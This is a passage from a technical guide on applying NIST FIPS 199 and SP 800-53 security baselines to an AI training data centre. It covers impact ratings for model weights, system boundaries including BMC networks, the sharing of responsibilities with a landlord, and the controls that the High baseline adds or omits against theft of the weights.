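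The building control ratings are lower than those in FIPS 199 for a similar system, which distributes electric power to a large military installation. NIST rates that system's sensor data High for both integrity and availability. The example site has comparable equipment, but a failure there would halt a commercial training run and inconvenience a benefits office. If the agency used the model to dispatch ambulances, the cooling data would probably need a High rating too.

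### Where judgement enters

SP 800-60 has no specific information type for model weights. Its first volume lists more than 170 types, but NIST organised them around the work of government, with entries such as debt collection and water transportation. "Research and Development" is about the closest. "Intellectual Property Protection" is a poor fit because it is listed under economic development, as a service that the government provides. The 2024 draft is unlikely to add a type for model weights, because NIST built its proposed list from a 2013 model of government functions and the official register of CUI categories.

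An agency may define its own information type or use the catch-all "General Information" type if it records a full description. A developer should do the same for model weights and checkpoints instead of using a rating meant for ordinary research. The Foundation for American Innovation found that widely used security standards also omit these assets, and it recommends that operators define them themselves.

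A new entry still doesn't settle whose losses count. If a thief copied the weights, the benefits agency could go on processing claims. An official who considered only the agency's losses might therefore rate the weights Low or leave them off the list, and the prompts would make the system Moderate overall. But the theft would put a large part of the developer's business at risk, and people could die if the thief used the model to attack hospitals.

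The wider view fits the text better, because FIPS 199 counts harm to individuals as well as to organisations and requires raters to consider "the overall national interest". SP 800-60 also tells them to list all the information in a system, whoever owns it. But an agency has little incentive to insist on the wider view, since a High rating makes the service more expensive and leaves it with fewer suppliers. A developer that wants High protection for its weights should rate them itself rather than wait for a customer to do so.

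Some model weights warrant a much lower confidentiality rating. If the developer had already published them, the rating would be "not applicable". If equally capable models were free to download, theft would do little additional harm. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) can raise the rating again. Guo and Tomlinson warn that developers may struggle to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive training data. A published model that the developer has fine-tuned on claimants' records should therefore be rated at least Moderate for confidentiality, as the records are.

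Financial loss is another matter of judgement, as FIPS 199 sets no figure at which a "significant" loss becomes a "major" one. If an hour on one accelerator costs $2, the example site spends $4.8 million a day on computing, and losing every checkpoint 30 days into a run would waste $144 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could reasonably rate that loss Moderate, but one with revenue of $500 million would find it hard to justify any rating below High.

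Prompts need a separate rating for each customer, because data in the same format can differ in sensitivity. The 2024 draft gives the example of three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. The first list covers newsletter subscribers, the second covers applicants for retirement benefits, and the third covers undercover law enforcement officers, where disclosure could get people killed.

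Raters should leave likelihood out of the impact rating. A developer that considers theft improbable can account for that later, in its risk assessment. NIST advises agencies to revisit a rating at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change or a rise in targeted threats. Three years is too long for AI, because a leading model can become ordinary well within that time. A developer should review its ratings whenever it starts training a new model.

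### How one High rating raises the whole system

To rate the system, the developer takes the highest rating in each column of the table:

SC example site = {(confidentiality, High), (integrity, Moderate), (availability, Moderate)}

It then takes the highest of those three:

impact level = max(High, Moderate, Moderate) = High

Only two of the 15 ratings in the table are High, but they put everything in the system on the High baseline, including the servers that clean training data and the controllers that run the chillers. NIST calls this the high-water mark. An agency cannot ask for an exemption, since FISMA has no provision for waiving the standard, but it can still tailor the baseline afterwards if it gives reasons.

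FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), justifies the high-water mark in a note, on the grounds that confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others. That is often true in a cluster. An intruder who alters a server's firmware, which is a loss of integrity, may then be able to read the weights in its memory. The argument is less convincing when the initial loss is of confidentiality, because copying the weights does not affect the chillers. The rule is cautious and simple to apply, but it can be expensive for a site whose High ratings are all for confidentiality.

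FIPS 199 requires system information, such as passwords, network routing tables and encryption keys, to be protected at the same level as the most sensitive user data on the system, so it does not need its own row in the table. A BMC password, for example, needs the same protection as the weights on the server that the BMC controls.

### Splitting the site into several systems

The developer could avoid some of this cost by dividing the site into separate systems. Suppose 1,500 of the 12,500 servers only prepare training data and never hold weights. The developer could put those servers in one Moderate system and the building controls in another, leaving 11,000 servers in a High system. It would then need the additional High controls on 88 per cent of its servers and on none of the cooling equipment.

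Moving the agency's work into a Moderate system would be harder. A server must hold the model's weights in memory to answer prompts, so it holds High information even if every prompt is Moderate. The agency would have to accept a different model, such as a published one, running on separate servers.

A split also creates work, because each system needs its own security plan, assessment and authorisation, and the developer must document every connection between them. The greater danger is that the systems are separate only in the documentation. If both use the same scheduler, or one network reaches all their BMCs, an intruder who takes over the shared part through the Moderate system can cross into the High one. Anything that two systems share should therefore meet the requirements of the more sensitive one. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as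 "Tier-0", a term for the systems that can control all the others.

At the example site, the building controls are a better candidate for separation than the data-preparation servers. They have their own equipment and staff, and they need to exchange only a few readings and alarms with the cluster. The data-preparation servers share a scheduler and storage with the training servers. Separating them properly would require building a second management plane, which is a lot of work for 12 per cent of the servers.

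Separate Moderate systems can also warrant a higher rating when combined. The 2024 draft lists aggregation and large interconnecting systems among the factors to consider when rating a system. If 30 agencies sent prompts through one gateway, its logs could be far more revealing than any one agency's records, and the developer might have to rate the logs High.

### Drawing the boundary

The authorization boundary encloses everything that one official approves as a single system. SP 800-60, which uses the older term "accreditation boundary", excludes connected systems that have their own approval. Equipment outside the boundary should therefore belong to another approved system or provide a service on terms that the developer has examined, because otherwise nobody has taken responsibility for it.

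The system boundary need not follow the walls of the building. As a practical test, a component belongs inside the boundary if someone who controlled it could read, alter or block access to the information that the system protects, unless the component has its own authorisation at a suitable impact level. The following table applies this test to the example site, with the building controls as a separate system.

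| Component | Where it falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, accelerators and the networks that join them | Inside | They hold and carry the weights |
| Scheduler, account servers and configuration tools | Inside | They can start a job on any server or give someone access to it |
| BMCs and their network | Inside | They control the servers from beneath the operating system |
| Storage for weights and checkpoints, with all backups | Inside | Every copy is as sensitive as the original |
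| AI gateway, data transfer nodes and logs | Inside | Outside traffic enters here, and the logs may contain agency prompts |
| Computers from which engineers administer the cluster | Inside | Their users have the powers of the management plane |
| Power and cooling controls (OT) | Separate Moderate system | They can halt the cluster but cannot read the weights, if the connection between the two is narrow |
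| Landlord's guards, badge system and fire protection | Outside, as inherited controls | The landlord operates them and the system relies on them |
| Another site that takes part in a training run | Inside, or a separate High system | It holds the same weights |
| Telecoms company's cables between sites | Outside | The developer encrypts the traffic, so it need not trust the company |

BMCs connect to the management zone over what Guo and Tomlinson call "out-of-band" networks, which are separate from the networks that carry the cluster's work. This separation is good practice, but it makes the BMC network easy to forget, because a diagram of the cluster's data traffic may not show it.

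The badge system is relevant to the system boundary because anyone who can issue a badge can let a stranger into the data halls. If the landlord's badge system also opens those doors, the developer should either bring the door controllers inside the boundary or fit its own locks.

### Dividing the responsibilities

Up to four organisations may share the work at the example site. The table covers the case in which the developer has hired another company, the cluster operator, to maintain its servers and networks. If the developer does that work itself, the two middle columns merge. "Inherited" marks the controls that the developer's system relies on the landlord to provide.

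| Task, with a related control | Landlord | Cluster operator | AI developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the system (RA-2) | Describes the building's control systems | Lists all equipment, including BMCs | Rates weights, checkpoints and training data | Rates its prompts and the answers |
| Controlling entry (PE-3) | **Inherited:** guards, front door and loading dock | Controls the data hall doors | Decides who may enter and reviews the logs | None |
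| Emergency power (PE-11) | **Inherited:** batteries and generators | Shuts servers down in order | Sets the required running time in the lease | States how long it can do without the service |
| Cooling (PE-14) | **Inherited:** chillers and their controls | Watches server temperatures | Sets temperature limits in the lease | None |
| Managing accounts (AC-2) | Manages its own staff's accounts on building systems | Manages administrators' accounts | Approves administrators and manages researchers' accounts | Tells the developer when a user leaves |
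| Updating software and firmware (SI-2) | Updates building controls | Updates servers, switches and BMCs | Sets deadlines and approves exceptions | None |
| Reporting incidents (IR-6) | Reports break-ins and power faults to the developer | Reports intrusions to the developer | Reports to the agency as the contract requires | Reports onward within the government |
| Accepting the remaining risk (CA-6) | None | Supplies evidence | Supplies evidence and decides for its own training work | A senior official decides for the agency's use |

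Most of these tasks involve more than one party. PE-3 is what NIST calls a hybrid control, because the system inherits part of it and provides the rest. A plan that marks PE-3 as entirely inherited would leave no one responsible for the data hall doors. The agency inherits most of its protection from the developer, which relies on the landlord, so an agency official may depend on a guard employed under a lease the agency has never seen.

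The parties also have some reason to distrust one another. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners fear sabotage, and data centre operators must guard against malicious code from their own tenants. A responsibility table cannot resolve that conflict, but it shows each party which others it relies on. The lease and other contracts should match the table.

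### How boundaries go wrong

Engineers who draw the boundary from a diagram of the cluster's data traffic may leave out the BMC network. An assessor would then find well-configured servers and report few faults without testing any of the 12,500 BMCs. The developer can catch the mistake by comparing its equipment list with the boundary diagram, if the list includes BMCs.

Cooling controls are left out of the boundary because the cluster team regards them as the landlord's, and the landlord may never have thought of them as a computer system that needs security. Guo and Tomlinson's draft excludes operational technology (OT), though they note that attacks on power and cooling can deny service. A developer that used the draft's scope as its system boundary would need a separate plan for the cooling controls. Leaving them outside the boundary is reasonable as long as somebody has assigned them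 an impact level and secured them.

Problems with an inherited control often begin with a vague lease term, such as "24-hour security". The developer marks the guards as an inherited control without checking what they do. The guards may let the chiller repair crew in without an escort, or the landlord may erase the entry logs after a week. The lease should therefore name each control and its parameters, such as which visitors need an escort and how long the landlord keeps the logs. It should also require the landlord to give notice before changing guard companies, and allow the developer to inspect whether the controls work.

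A boundary around a single building can also miss part of a training run. Developers sometimes train one model across several sites because no single site has enough power, and Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft's use of dedicated fibre-optic cables to link its data centres for this purpose. Suppose the developer adds a second building 50 kilometres away. In a common arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the weights and the two exchange updates throughout the run. If the boundary still encloses only the first building, the High baseline protects one copy, while the other may have only the security that the second building's landlord installed. The weights have the same rating at both sites, so the second building needs High controls before the first checkpoint arrives there.

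## What the High baseline adds to Moderate

With a High rating, the developer at the example site starts with a list of 370 controls and enhancements, 83 more than with a Moderate rating. The list comes from SP 800-53B, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), whose tables show which baselines include each item in the catalogue. Most of the 83 additions make an existing safeguard stricter or more automatic. A sizeable group keeps the system running through a disaster, and few deal specifically with theft.

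### How many controls each baseline contains

Counting the marks in the tables gives the following totals, which match those in cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial tally.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 131 | 177 | 188 |
| Enhancements | 18 | 110 | 182 |
| Total | 149 | 287 | 370 |

The High baseline makes 83 additions to Moderate. Only 11 are new controls, and the other 72 are enhancements, nearly all to controls that a Moderate system already has. The step from Low to Moderate is bigger, with 138 additions, 46 of them new controls.

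Fifteen of the 83 additions have "automated", "automatic" or "automation" in their titles. For instance, Moderate requires an inventory of the system's components, and High requires software that keeps the inventory up to date. An operator with 12,500 servers would probably automate such work whatever the system's rating, so the extra cost of High may be smaller than the number of additions suggests.

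The next table covers every family that gains controls or enhancements at High. It leaves out training (AT) and planning (PL), which are the same at Moderate and High. It also leaves out programme management, whose controls apply across an organisation regardless of impact level, and the family on personal information, which belongs to a separate privacy baseline.

| Family | Moderate | High | What High adds |
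|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC) | 39 | 46 | Set conditions on accounts, such as hours of use (AC-2(11)), and watch for unusual use (AC-2(12)); stop encrypted traffic from bypassing flow controls (AC-4(4)); allow powerful commands over the network only for a compelling need (AC-6(3)); limit simultaneous sessions (AC-10); restrict wireless settings and signal range (AC-18(4), AC-18(5)) |
| Audit (AU) | 16 | 25 | Warn staff when log storage fills up or logging fails (AU-5(1), AU-5(2)); analyse logs together with other monitoring data and door records (AU-6(5), AU-6(6)); keep logs on a separate machine and protect them with cryptography (AU-9(2), AU-9(3)); prove who took an action (AU-10); build one time-ordered trail (AU-12(1)); let authorised staff adjust logging (AU-12(3)) |
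| Assessment (CA) | 10 | 14 | Carry out specialised assessments (CA-2(2)); check permission before transferring data between systems (CA-3(6)); hire an independent team to try to break in (CA-8, CA-8(1)) |
| Configuration (CM) | 24 | 32 | Block changes until someone approves them (CM-3(1)); manage changes to cryptography (CM-3(6)); test changes on separate equipment (CM-4(1)); enforce and record the right to make changes automatically (CM-5(1)); check settings automatically and respond to unauthorised changes (CM-6(1), CM-6(2)); automate the inventory and name someone responsible for each component (CM-8(2), CM-8(4)) |
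| Contingency planning (CP) | 23 | 35 | Plan capacity and keep essential work going (CP-2(2), CP-2(5)); rehearse with simulated events and at the alternate site (CP-3(1), CP-4(2)); prepare alternate storage and processing sites (CP-6(2), CP-7(4)); use separate telecoms suppliers that have their own plans (CP-8(3), CP-8(4)); test, separate and send away backups (CP-9(2), CP-9(3), CP-9(5)); restore components by a deadline (CP-10(4)) |
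| Identification (IA) | 24 | 26 | Identify each person who uses a shared account (IA-2(5)); check identity in person (IA-12(4)) |
| Incident response (IR) | 13 | 18 | Train with simulations (IR-2(1), IR-2(2)); connect information about separate incidents (IR-4(4)); keep a combined response team ready (IR-4(11)); track incidents automatically (IR-5(1)) |
| Maintenance (MA) | 9 | 12 | Schedule and record repairs automatically (MA-2(2)); allow remote repair only from a comparably secure system, or remove and wipe the component first (MA-4(3)); supervise repair staff who lack access rights (MA-5(1)) |
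| Media protection (MP) | 7 | 10 | Approve, record and verify the wiping of storage (MP-6(1)); test the wiping equipment (MP-6(2)); wipe portable drives before connecting them (MP-6(3)) |
| Physical (PE) | 18 | 25 | Seven additions, set out below |
| Personnel (PS) | 9 | 10 | Automatically notify staff of a departure or disable the leaver's access (PS-4(2)) |
| Risk assessment (RA) | 10 | 11 | Find out what outsiders can learn about the system, and respond (RA-5(4)) |
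| Acquisition (SA) | 17 | 21 | Require suppliers to deliver products securely configured (SA-4(5)), provide training (SA-16), document the security design (SA-17) and use screened engineers (SA-21) |
| System protection (SC) | 25 | 30 | Isolate security functions (SC-3); keep the system secure if a boundary device fails (SC-7(18)); isolate chosen components (SC-7(21)); keep information available if users lose their keys (SC-12(1)); fail into a known state (SC-24) |
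| Integrity (SI) | 18 | 28 | Make encrypted traffic visible to monitoring tools (SI-4(10)); add automatic alerts, wireless monitoring and closer monitoring of administrators (SI-4(12), SI-4(14), SI-4(20)); find unauthorised network services (SI-4(22)); distribute alerts automatically (SI-5(1)); test that security functions work (SI-6); report and respond to tampering (SI-7(2), SI-7(5)); authenticate code before installation (SI-7(15)) |
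| Supply chain (SR) | 12 | 14 | Run a programme of tamper protection (SR-9) throughout a product's life (SR-9(1)) |

### The physical additions

High adds six physical enhancements and one new control, PE-18.

| Addition | What Moderate already requires | What High adds |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3(1) | Control entry to the building | Control entry to the spaces that contain the system |
| PE-6(4) | Watch the building with alarms and surveillance equipment | Watch access to the spaces that contain the system |
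| PE-8(1) | Keep and review visitor records | Use automated tools to keep and review them |
| PE-11(1) | Supply enough short-term power for an orderly shutdown or a switch to another source | Supply enough power for minimum operations through a long outage |
| PE-13(2) | Install fire suppression, with automatic fire detection | Make the suppression automatic too, and have it notify staff and emergency responders |
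| PE-15(1) | Provide shutoff valves that staff know about and can reach | Detect water near the system automatically and alert staff |
| PE-18 | No equivalent | Place components where hazards and intruders are least likely to reach them |

PE-3(1) controls physical access to the system, and PE-6(4) monitors it. A badge reader on a data hall door enforces the developer's list of authorised people, while a camera or door alarm can show that two people entered on one badge. Both enhancements leave the operator to specify the spaces they cover. The developer should name the rooms that hold storage, network equipment and management servers as well as the data halls, because someone who reached a management server would not need to go near an accelerator.

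PE-11(1) requires backup power only for the minimum capability that the organisation needs, so the developer does not have to install 150 megawatts of generators. It could reasonably stop training during a long outage, and might use 5 megawatts to run storage, door controls, cameras, the management plane and enough cooling for that equipment. If an ambulance service depended on the model, the minimum would be much higher.

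Water detection matters more at an AI facility than in an ordinary server room if pipes carry coolant to the racks. PE-18 applies earlier, when the developer decides where to put equipment. Storage for checkpoints should not be beside the loading dock or under a chilled-water main, and moving it after construction would be expensive.

None of the seven additions requires guards to search people as they leave. PE-16, which is in all three baselines, requires the organisation to control components that enter or leave the facility, but it does not specify a search. PE-3(2) covers checks at the perimeter for stolen information or equipment, but NIST has left it out of every baseline. This omission matters at the example site because one drive can hold all the weights.

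### How much of High is about staying online

Contingency planning gains 12 items, more than any other family. All 12 are on NIST's list of controls that support only availability, as are three of the physical additions: long-term power, automatic fire suppression and water detection.

| Objective that the addition supports | Number of the 83 additions |
|---|---|
| Availability only | 15 |
| Integrity only | 2 |
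| Confidentiality only | 2 |
| No single objective on NIST's lists | 64 |

Only two of the additions, MP-6(1) and MP-6(2), protect confidentiality alone, and both concern wiping storage. High still helps against theft, because many of the 64 items protect confidentiality along with something else. PE-3(1), for example, keeps out both thieves and saboteurs. But a developer that chose High solely to protect its weights would also take on a good deal of disaster planning.

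The example site is in this position, with a High rating for confidentiality but only Moderate ratings for integrity and availability. NIST allows an organisation to downgrade a control that supports a single objective if the original rating for that objective justifies the change, a risk assessment supports it, and it does not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. The developer could therefore seek to drop the 15 availability additions and keep the Moderate versions.

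An AI data centre operator should be more cautious about dropping the two integrity additions, CM-5(1) and SI-7(5). CM-5(1) governs who can change the system, and SI-7(5) governs how it responds to tampering. Tampered firmware can expose the model weights, so dropping these controls could weaken the weights' protection, even if it seems reasonable.

The contingency additions can be expensive. Moderate already includes an alternate processing site (CP-7), and High requires the operator to prepare it for use (CP-7(4)). Duplicating every accelerator would cost another $2 billion. But the requirement covers essential functions, and the developer could decide that only the agency's service is essential. If 200 servers were enough to run it, their 1,600 accelerators would cost $32 million at $20,000 each.

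Backups can also put confidentiality at risk. CP-9(5) requires the operator to send backup information to an alternate storage site. That site also needs High protection if the backup includes the weights. Moderate and High both include cryptographic protection for backups (CP-9(8)), but anyone who obtained the key could still read the copy. The developer might therefore keep fewer backups of its weights than of its software.

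### Logs, settings and changes

Most of the nine audit additions make logs hard to erase or easier to use together. AU-6(6), for example, requires the operator to correlate logs with information from physical monitoring. Suppose door records show an engineer leaving at 6 p.m., and her account logs in from a console inside a data hall at 2 a.m. Neither record is suspicious alone, but comparing them should reveal the mismatch.

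AU-9(2) requires the operator to store logs on a physically separate system at an interval it sets. This protects the logs from someone who takes over the machine that produced them. At an AI facility, if the same management plane controls the log server and the cluster, an intruder who controls that plane may be able to erase both copies. The developer should therefore give the log server its own administrators.

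The configuration additions suit a large cluster particularly well. At ten minutes each, checking the settings on all 12,500 BMCs by hand would take an engineer more than 2,000 hours, about a working year. CM-6(1) requires automated tools for this work. CM-4(1) requires the operator to examine changes in a separate test environment before making them on the live system. The developer would probably need to try new firmware on a few spare servers before installing it across the site.

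### Isolation and trusted code

SC-7(21) requires the operator to isolate some components with boundary protections, such as firewalls or separate networks, but does not specify which components. The developer could separate the storage for weights and checkpoints from everything else, or it could isolate the payroll server and leave the checkpoints reachable from every researcher's computer. An assessor might accept that either choice satisfies the wording, although the second would be hard to defend in a risk assessment.

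Isolation is harder inside the cluster, because accelerators working on the same training run have to exchange data constantly. The Foundation for American Innovation says that most traffic in a training cluster moves within the facility, at very high volume, and that accelerator networks lack the points where ordinary security tools inspect and block traffic. It adds that monitoring techniques from office computing may not work at those speeds. A sensible use of SC-7(21) is therefore to put the boundary around the group of accelerators and inspect what crosses it.

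AC-4(4) is about as close as High comes to a specific defence against someone sending the weights out. A thief can encrypt a file to hide its contents from a filter. AC-4(4) requires the operator to stop encrypted information from bypassing its flow controls, for example by decrypting or blocking it. SI-4(10) likewise requires the operator to make encrypted traffic visible to monitoring tools. Neither enhancement limits how much data may leave.

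SI-7(15) requires the operator to use cryptography to authenticate chosen software or firmware before installing it. For a BMC, this normally means checking the manufacturer's digital signature on an update. The check should stop a forged update, but it will pass a genuine one that is flawed. It also would not by itself reveal that someone had altered the firmware after installation. Integrity checks under SI-7(1), which Moderate includes, could find such a change, depending on which firmware they cover and when the operator runs them. The enhancements for verifying the boot process and protecting boot firmware, SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), are not in any baseline.

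When a check finds tampering, SI-7(5) requires an automatic response. The operator can shut the system down, restart it or apply other controls. At $2 per accelerator-hour, shutting down the whole example site for an hour would waste $200,000 of computing. A better response would be to remove the affected server from the training run automatically and leave the rest working while staff investigate.

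### Little change in the supply chain family

The number of supply chain requirements rises only slightly with the impact level, from 11 at Low to 12 at Moderate and 14 at High. All three baselines require operators to inspect components and guard against counterfeits. High adds SR-9, which requires a programme for resisting and detecting tampering, and SR-9(1), which extends that programme to several stages of the product's life. These can include design, manufacture, delivery and disposal.

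A developer buying 100,000 accelerators could ask for tamper-evident packaging and compare serial numbers on arrival, but it would have more trouble influencing the chip's design. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that few companies make the main AI components, which reduces a buyer's leverage. SR-4, which requires a record of where components came from and who has handled them, is not in any baseline.

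### What even High leaves out

Most of the catalogue's roughly one thousand active controls and enhancements are in no baseline. Many of these deal with uncommon equipment or repeat a safeguard in stronger form, so leaving them out is sensible. However, the following omitted controls and enhancements would be useful at a facility that holds valuable model weights.

| Item missing from High | What it would require | Why an AI developer might want it |
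|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorised people approve a chosen action | One administrator could not export the weights alone |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes | Two people approve chosen changes to the system | One administrator could not quietly turn off a protection |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Stop information from leaving without permission, and test those defences | Theft of the weights is the main danger |
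| PE-3(2), facility and systems | Check at the perimeter for stolen information or components | A visitor or employee could carry the weights out on a drive |
| PE-19, information leakage | Protect against leaks through electromagnetic signals | A well-equipped spy might collect signals from outside a room |
| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | Use hardware to separate security domains and enforce policy between them | A software flaw alone should not open a path to the weights |
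| RA-10, threat hunting | Search for intruders who have evaded existing controls | A patient intruder may cause no obvious alarm |

These items differ a good deal in how hard they are to adopt. Dual authorization for exporting weights would interrupt engineers only when they export weights, so the developer could adopt it easily. Emissions protection (PE-19) may require shielded rooms and special cabling. The developer should first assess whether an attacker could get close enough to collect a useful signal and recover something valuable from it. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data centre standards rarely require sufficient emissions controls outside classified settings, but that does not show that every AI facility needs them.

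High does not include SC-7(10), which explicitly requires an operator to prevent exfiltration and test whether the prevention works. The baseline does include access controls, boundary protection, encryption and monitoring, all of which can obstruct a theft. But an operator could pass an assessment of High without ever trying to get a dummy file the size of its model past those controls.

### Assumptions about the attacker

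The assumptions stated in SP 800-53B partly explain these gaps. NIST built the baselines for organisations in general. It assumed that systems are networked, general-purpose and used by several people, who may not all have access to the same information. It also assumed that the information stays useful for days or weeks, and that the organisation has the resources to carry out the controls.

Most of these assumptions hold at the example site. Weights remain useful for months, and a checkpoint is worth stealing even if the developer plans to delete it tomorrow. A company that can buy 100,000 accelerators can afford a security team. "General-purpose" fits least well, because the accelerator network has one specialised job and does not work much like an office network. Where an assumption fails, NIST says some baseline controls may not apply and the organisation can tailor them.

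NIST then lists five circumstances that the baselines do not address:

- Insider threats exist within the organisation.
- The system handles classified information.
- Advanced persistent threats exist within the organisation. These are skilled and well-funded attackers, often working for a state, who may remain hidden for a long time.
- The information needs specialised protection under a law, regulation or policy.
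- The system communicates with systems in other security domains, which operate under different security policies.

NIST says that if any of these applies, the organisation is likely to need additional controls from the catalogue. The first and third closely match the attackers that the Foundation for American Innovation expects at frontier training facilities. By NIST's guidance, a developer that shares this view of the threat should therefore treat High as incomplete.

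An organisation chooses the High baseline according to the harm a loss would cause, but some of its controls also address attackers. All three baselines require training on insider threats (AT-2(2)). Moderate adds separation of duties (AC-5) and a requirement to disable the accounts of people who pose a high risk (AC-2(13)). High adds closer monitoring of administrators (SI-4(20)) and specialised assessments (CA-2(2)), which can include one of insider threats. SP 800-53B also states in a footnote that the baselines consider the nature of threats as far as feasible when those threats keep changing.

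These controls make misuse by an employee harder to carry out or easier to notice. They do less to stop a trusted administrator who has secretly agreed to help a foreign intelligence service. If her job includes copying checkpoints, High requires a reliable record of the actions the operator selects and extra monitoring of her account, but it doesn't require a second person to approve the copy. High also omits IR-4(6), which covers handling incidents that involve insiders. NIST places the broader insider threat programme (PM-12) among the controls for the whole organisation, so an operator that works only from the High column will miss it.

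The text on advanced persistent threats is more open to interpretation. It refers to attackers who "exist within organizations", which could mean that NIST intended the baselines to keep such attackers out but not to deal with them once they are inside. High makes entry harder, and its penetration tests can reveal weaknesses that a state might use. But NIST leaves training on these threats (AT-2(5)) and threat hunting out of every baseline.

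NIST does not claim that an organisation can stop a particular class of attacker by implementing High. SP 800-53B's executive summary could suggest that High is meant to withstand a hostile state, because it quotes a 2017 Defense Science Board warning about America's most capable adversaries and presents the baselines as a response. The statement of assumptions is the better guide because it explains how NIST chose the controls, while the summary describes the wider problem that NIST hoped to help with.

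### What the government adds above High

FedRAMP's Rev5 route includes more controls than NIST's baselines, as well as setting parameters. The table compares its baselines with NIST's High baseline.

| | NIST High | FedRAMP Moderate (Rev5) | FedRAMP High (Rev5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and enhancements | 370 | 323 | 410 |
| Review the list of people allowed into the facility (PE-2) | Organisation sets the interval | At least every year | At least every 90 days |
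| Review accounts with administrator powers (AC-2) | Organisation sets the interval | Every quarter | Every month |
| Disable an unused account (AC-2(3)) | Organisation sets the period | After 90 days | After 35 days |

Under NIST's wording alone, the developer could review its list of authorised visitors and staff every three years and record that as its chosen interval. FedRAMP High would require at least 12 reviews in the same period.

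FedRAMP High also fills some of the gaps in NIST's baseline. Its 40 extra items include SC-7(10) on exfiltration, IR-4(6) on insider incidents and CA-8(2), which requires exercises that simulate attackers. It does not include AC-3(2), PE-19 or SC-49. FedRAMP High is therefore a better voluntary starting point for a private developer than NIST High, although some of its items make sense only for a cloud service.

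The Defense Department's IL5 builds on FedRAMP with additions called FedRAMP+. The department drew many of them from CNSSI 1253, the instruction for national security systems, and also sets its own parameters. Its cloud rules have generally required IL5 services to run on infrastructure reserved for federal customers, so the developer usually could not put an IL5 service on the servers that run its public chatbot, even if those servers met every control in NIST High.

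CNSSI 1253 has no single total to compare with 370 because it rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. Each rating has three possible values, which gives 27 combinations. A system with the example site's ratings would take the High selections for confidentiality and the Moderate selections for the other two, avoiding much of the disaster planning that the high-water mark requires.

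Unlike the civilian baselines, the instruction also assumes that insider threats exist in the organisations that run national security systems, and that advanced persistent threats are targeting those systems and may already be inside them, so it selects additional controls. It is closer than the civilian baselines to what a frontier developer needs, but it was written for government systems and does not specifically address accelerator networks or model weights.

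IL6, for information classified up to Secret, combines several of these layers. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a web tool for a proposed AI security standard, lists them in order as FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, the Classified Information Overlay and FedRAMP+. According to the catalog, a later layer takes precedence over an earlier one where they conflict. If FedRAMP High set a review interval of 90 days and FedRAMP+ set 30, the provider would use 30. It would use the FedRAMP+ interval even if that were the longer of the two.

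A private developer can borrow controls from IL6 even though officials normally cannot classify its weights. The SL5 catalogue, which aims to protect frontier AI against states, starts from IL6, then changes the selection of controls and adds new ones.

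## Tailoring the baseline with an overlay

NIST expects an organisation to adjust a baseline to suit its own system and record its reasons, a process it calls tailoring. An overlay is a published set of tailoring decisions for one kind of system, so each operator doesn't have to repeat the work. NIST's *Overlay Overview* allows an overlay to start from a baseline or stand on its own. The developer at the example site can choose from several overlays, but none matches both its High rating and the attackers it worries about.

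### How tailoring works

In SP 800-53B, NIST describes six tailoring activities and leaves room for others. The examples below are invented.

| Activity | What it allows | Example at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Identify inherited controls | Rely on a control that another party operates, after checking that it protects the system well enough | The landlord's guards at the front door (PE-3) |
| Apply scoping considerations | Drop a control that has nothing to act on, or limit it to some components | The data halls have no wireless network, so limits on who may configure one (AC-18(4)) do not apply there |
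| Select compensating controls | Replace an impractical control with comparable protection | A substitute for virus scans on the compute servers (SI-3) |
| Assign parameter values | Fill in the blanks | Review the list of people allowed into the data halls every 30 days (PE-2) |
| Supplement the baseline | Add controls from the rest of the catalogue | Two people approve every export of weights (AC-3(2)) |
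| Add specifications | Explain how to build a control without changing its meaning | Name the door records and login records that staff must compare (AU-6(6)) |

Scoping needs care because similar-sounding controls can have different purposes. A site without wireless equipment does not need AC-18(4), but it should keep SI-4(14), which looks for unauthorised wireless devices. NIST also accepts scoping where a control would interfere with the organisation's work or endanger people, and where equipment has very limited functions, as many sensors do. An agency cannot drop a control that a statute, regulation or policy requires, and the White House budget office can forbid agencies to tailor particular controls.

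After scoping, an organisation can use a compensating control where the system still needs the protection but the baseline control is technically infeasible, too expensive or harmful to the organisation's work. It must look in the SP 800-53 catalogue first and go elsewhere only if it finds nothing suitable. It must explain why it could not implement the original control and how the replacement meets the same need, and it must assess and accept the risk of using the replacement. NIST gives the example of a small organisation that has too few staff to separate duties, so it audits them more often instead.

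A parameter becomes part of the control once the organisation sets it. If the developer writes "every 30 days" into its plan but reviews the access list after 60, it has failed PE-2, even though it could have chosen 60 days.

The system security plan must account for every control in the chosen baseline, which means 370 entries for the High baseline. If the organisation drops a control, the plan must still list it and give the reason. Responsible officials approve those reasons when they approve the plan, so dropping a control without an entry is a fault even if the organisation had a good reason.

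### A worked case: virus scans on compute servers

Engineers have reason to resist virus scanners on servers that train models, because scanning slows training. Control SI-3, which is in all three baselines, requires protection against malicious code at the system's entry and exit points, automatic updates, periodic scans of the system, and real-time scans of files from outside. The operator decides how often to run the periodic scans and whether the real-time scans run on individual machines, at the network's entry and exit points, or both.

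The developer can therefore comply with SI-3 by running real-time scans on the AI gateway, the data transfer nodes and its engineers' computers, but not on the compute servers. If its service comes under FedRAMP, it should first check whether the programme has already set these parameters. Periodic scans of the compute servers are harder to avoid, because those servers are part of the system.

The cost of those scans depends on when they run. Suppose a daily scan takes half an hour and slows a server by 10 per cent. Servers in a training run repeatedly wait for one another, so one slow server holds up the rest. If the developer scans all 12,500 servers at once, it loses about three minutes of the cluster's work, worth $10,000. If it staggers the scans so that some server is always being scanned, the whole run is 10 per cent slower all day, which costs $480,000.

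Speed alone is a weak reason to drop the scans, since scheduling solves most of the problem. A better reason is that the scanner typically needs administrator privileges on every server and updates itself often. An attacker who corrupted those updates could reach the weights on all 12,500 servers, and even an accidental fault in an update could crash the training run.

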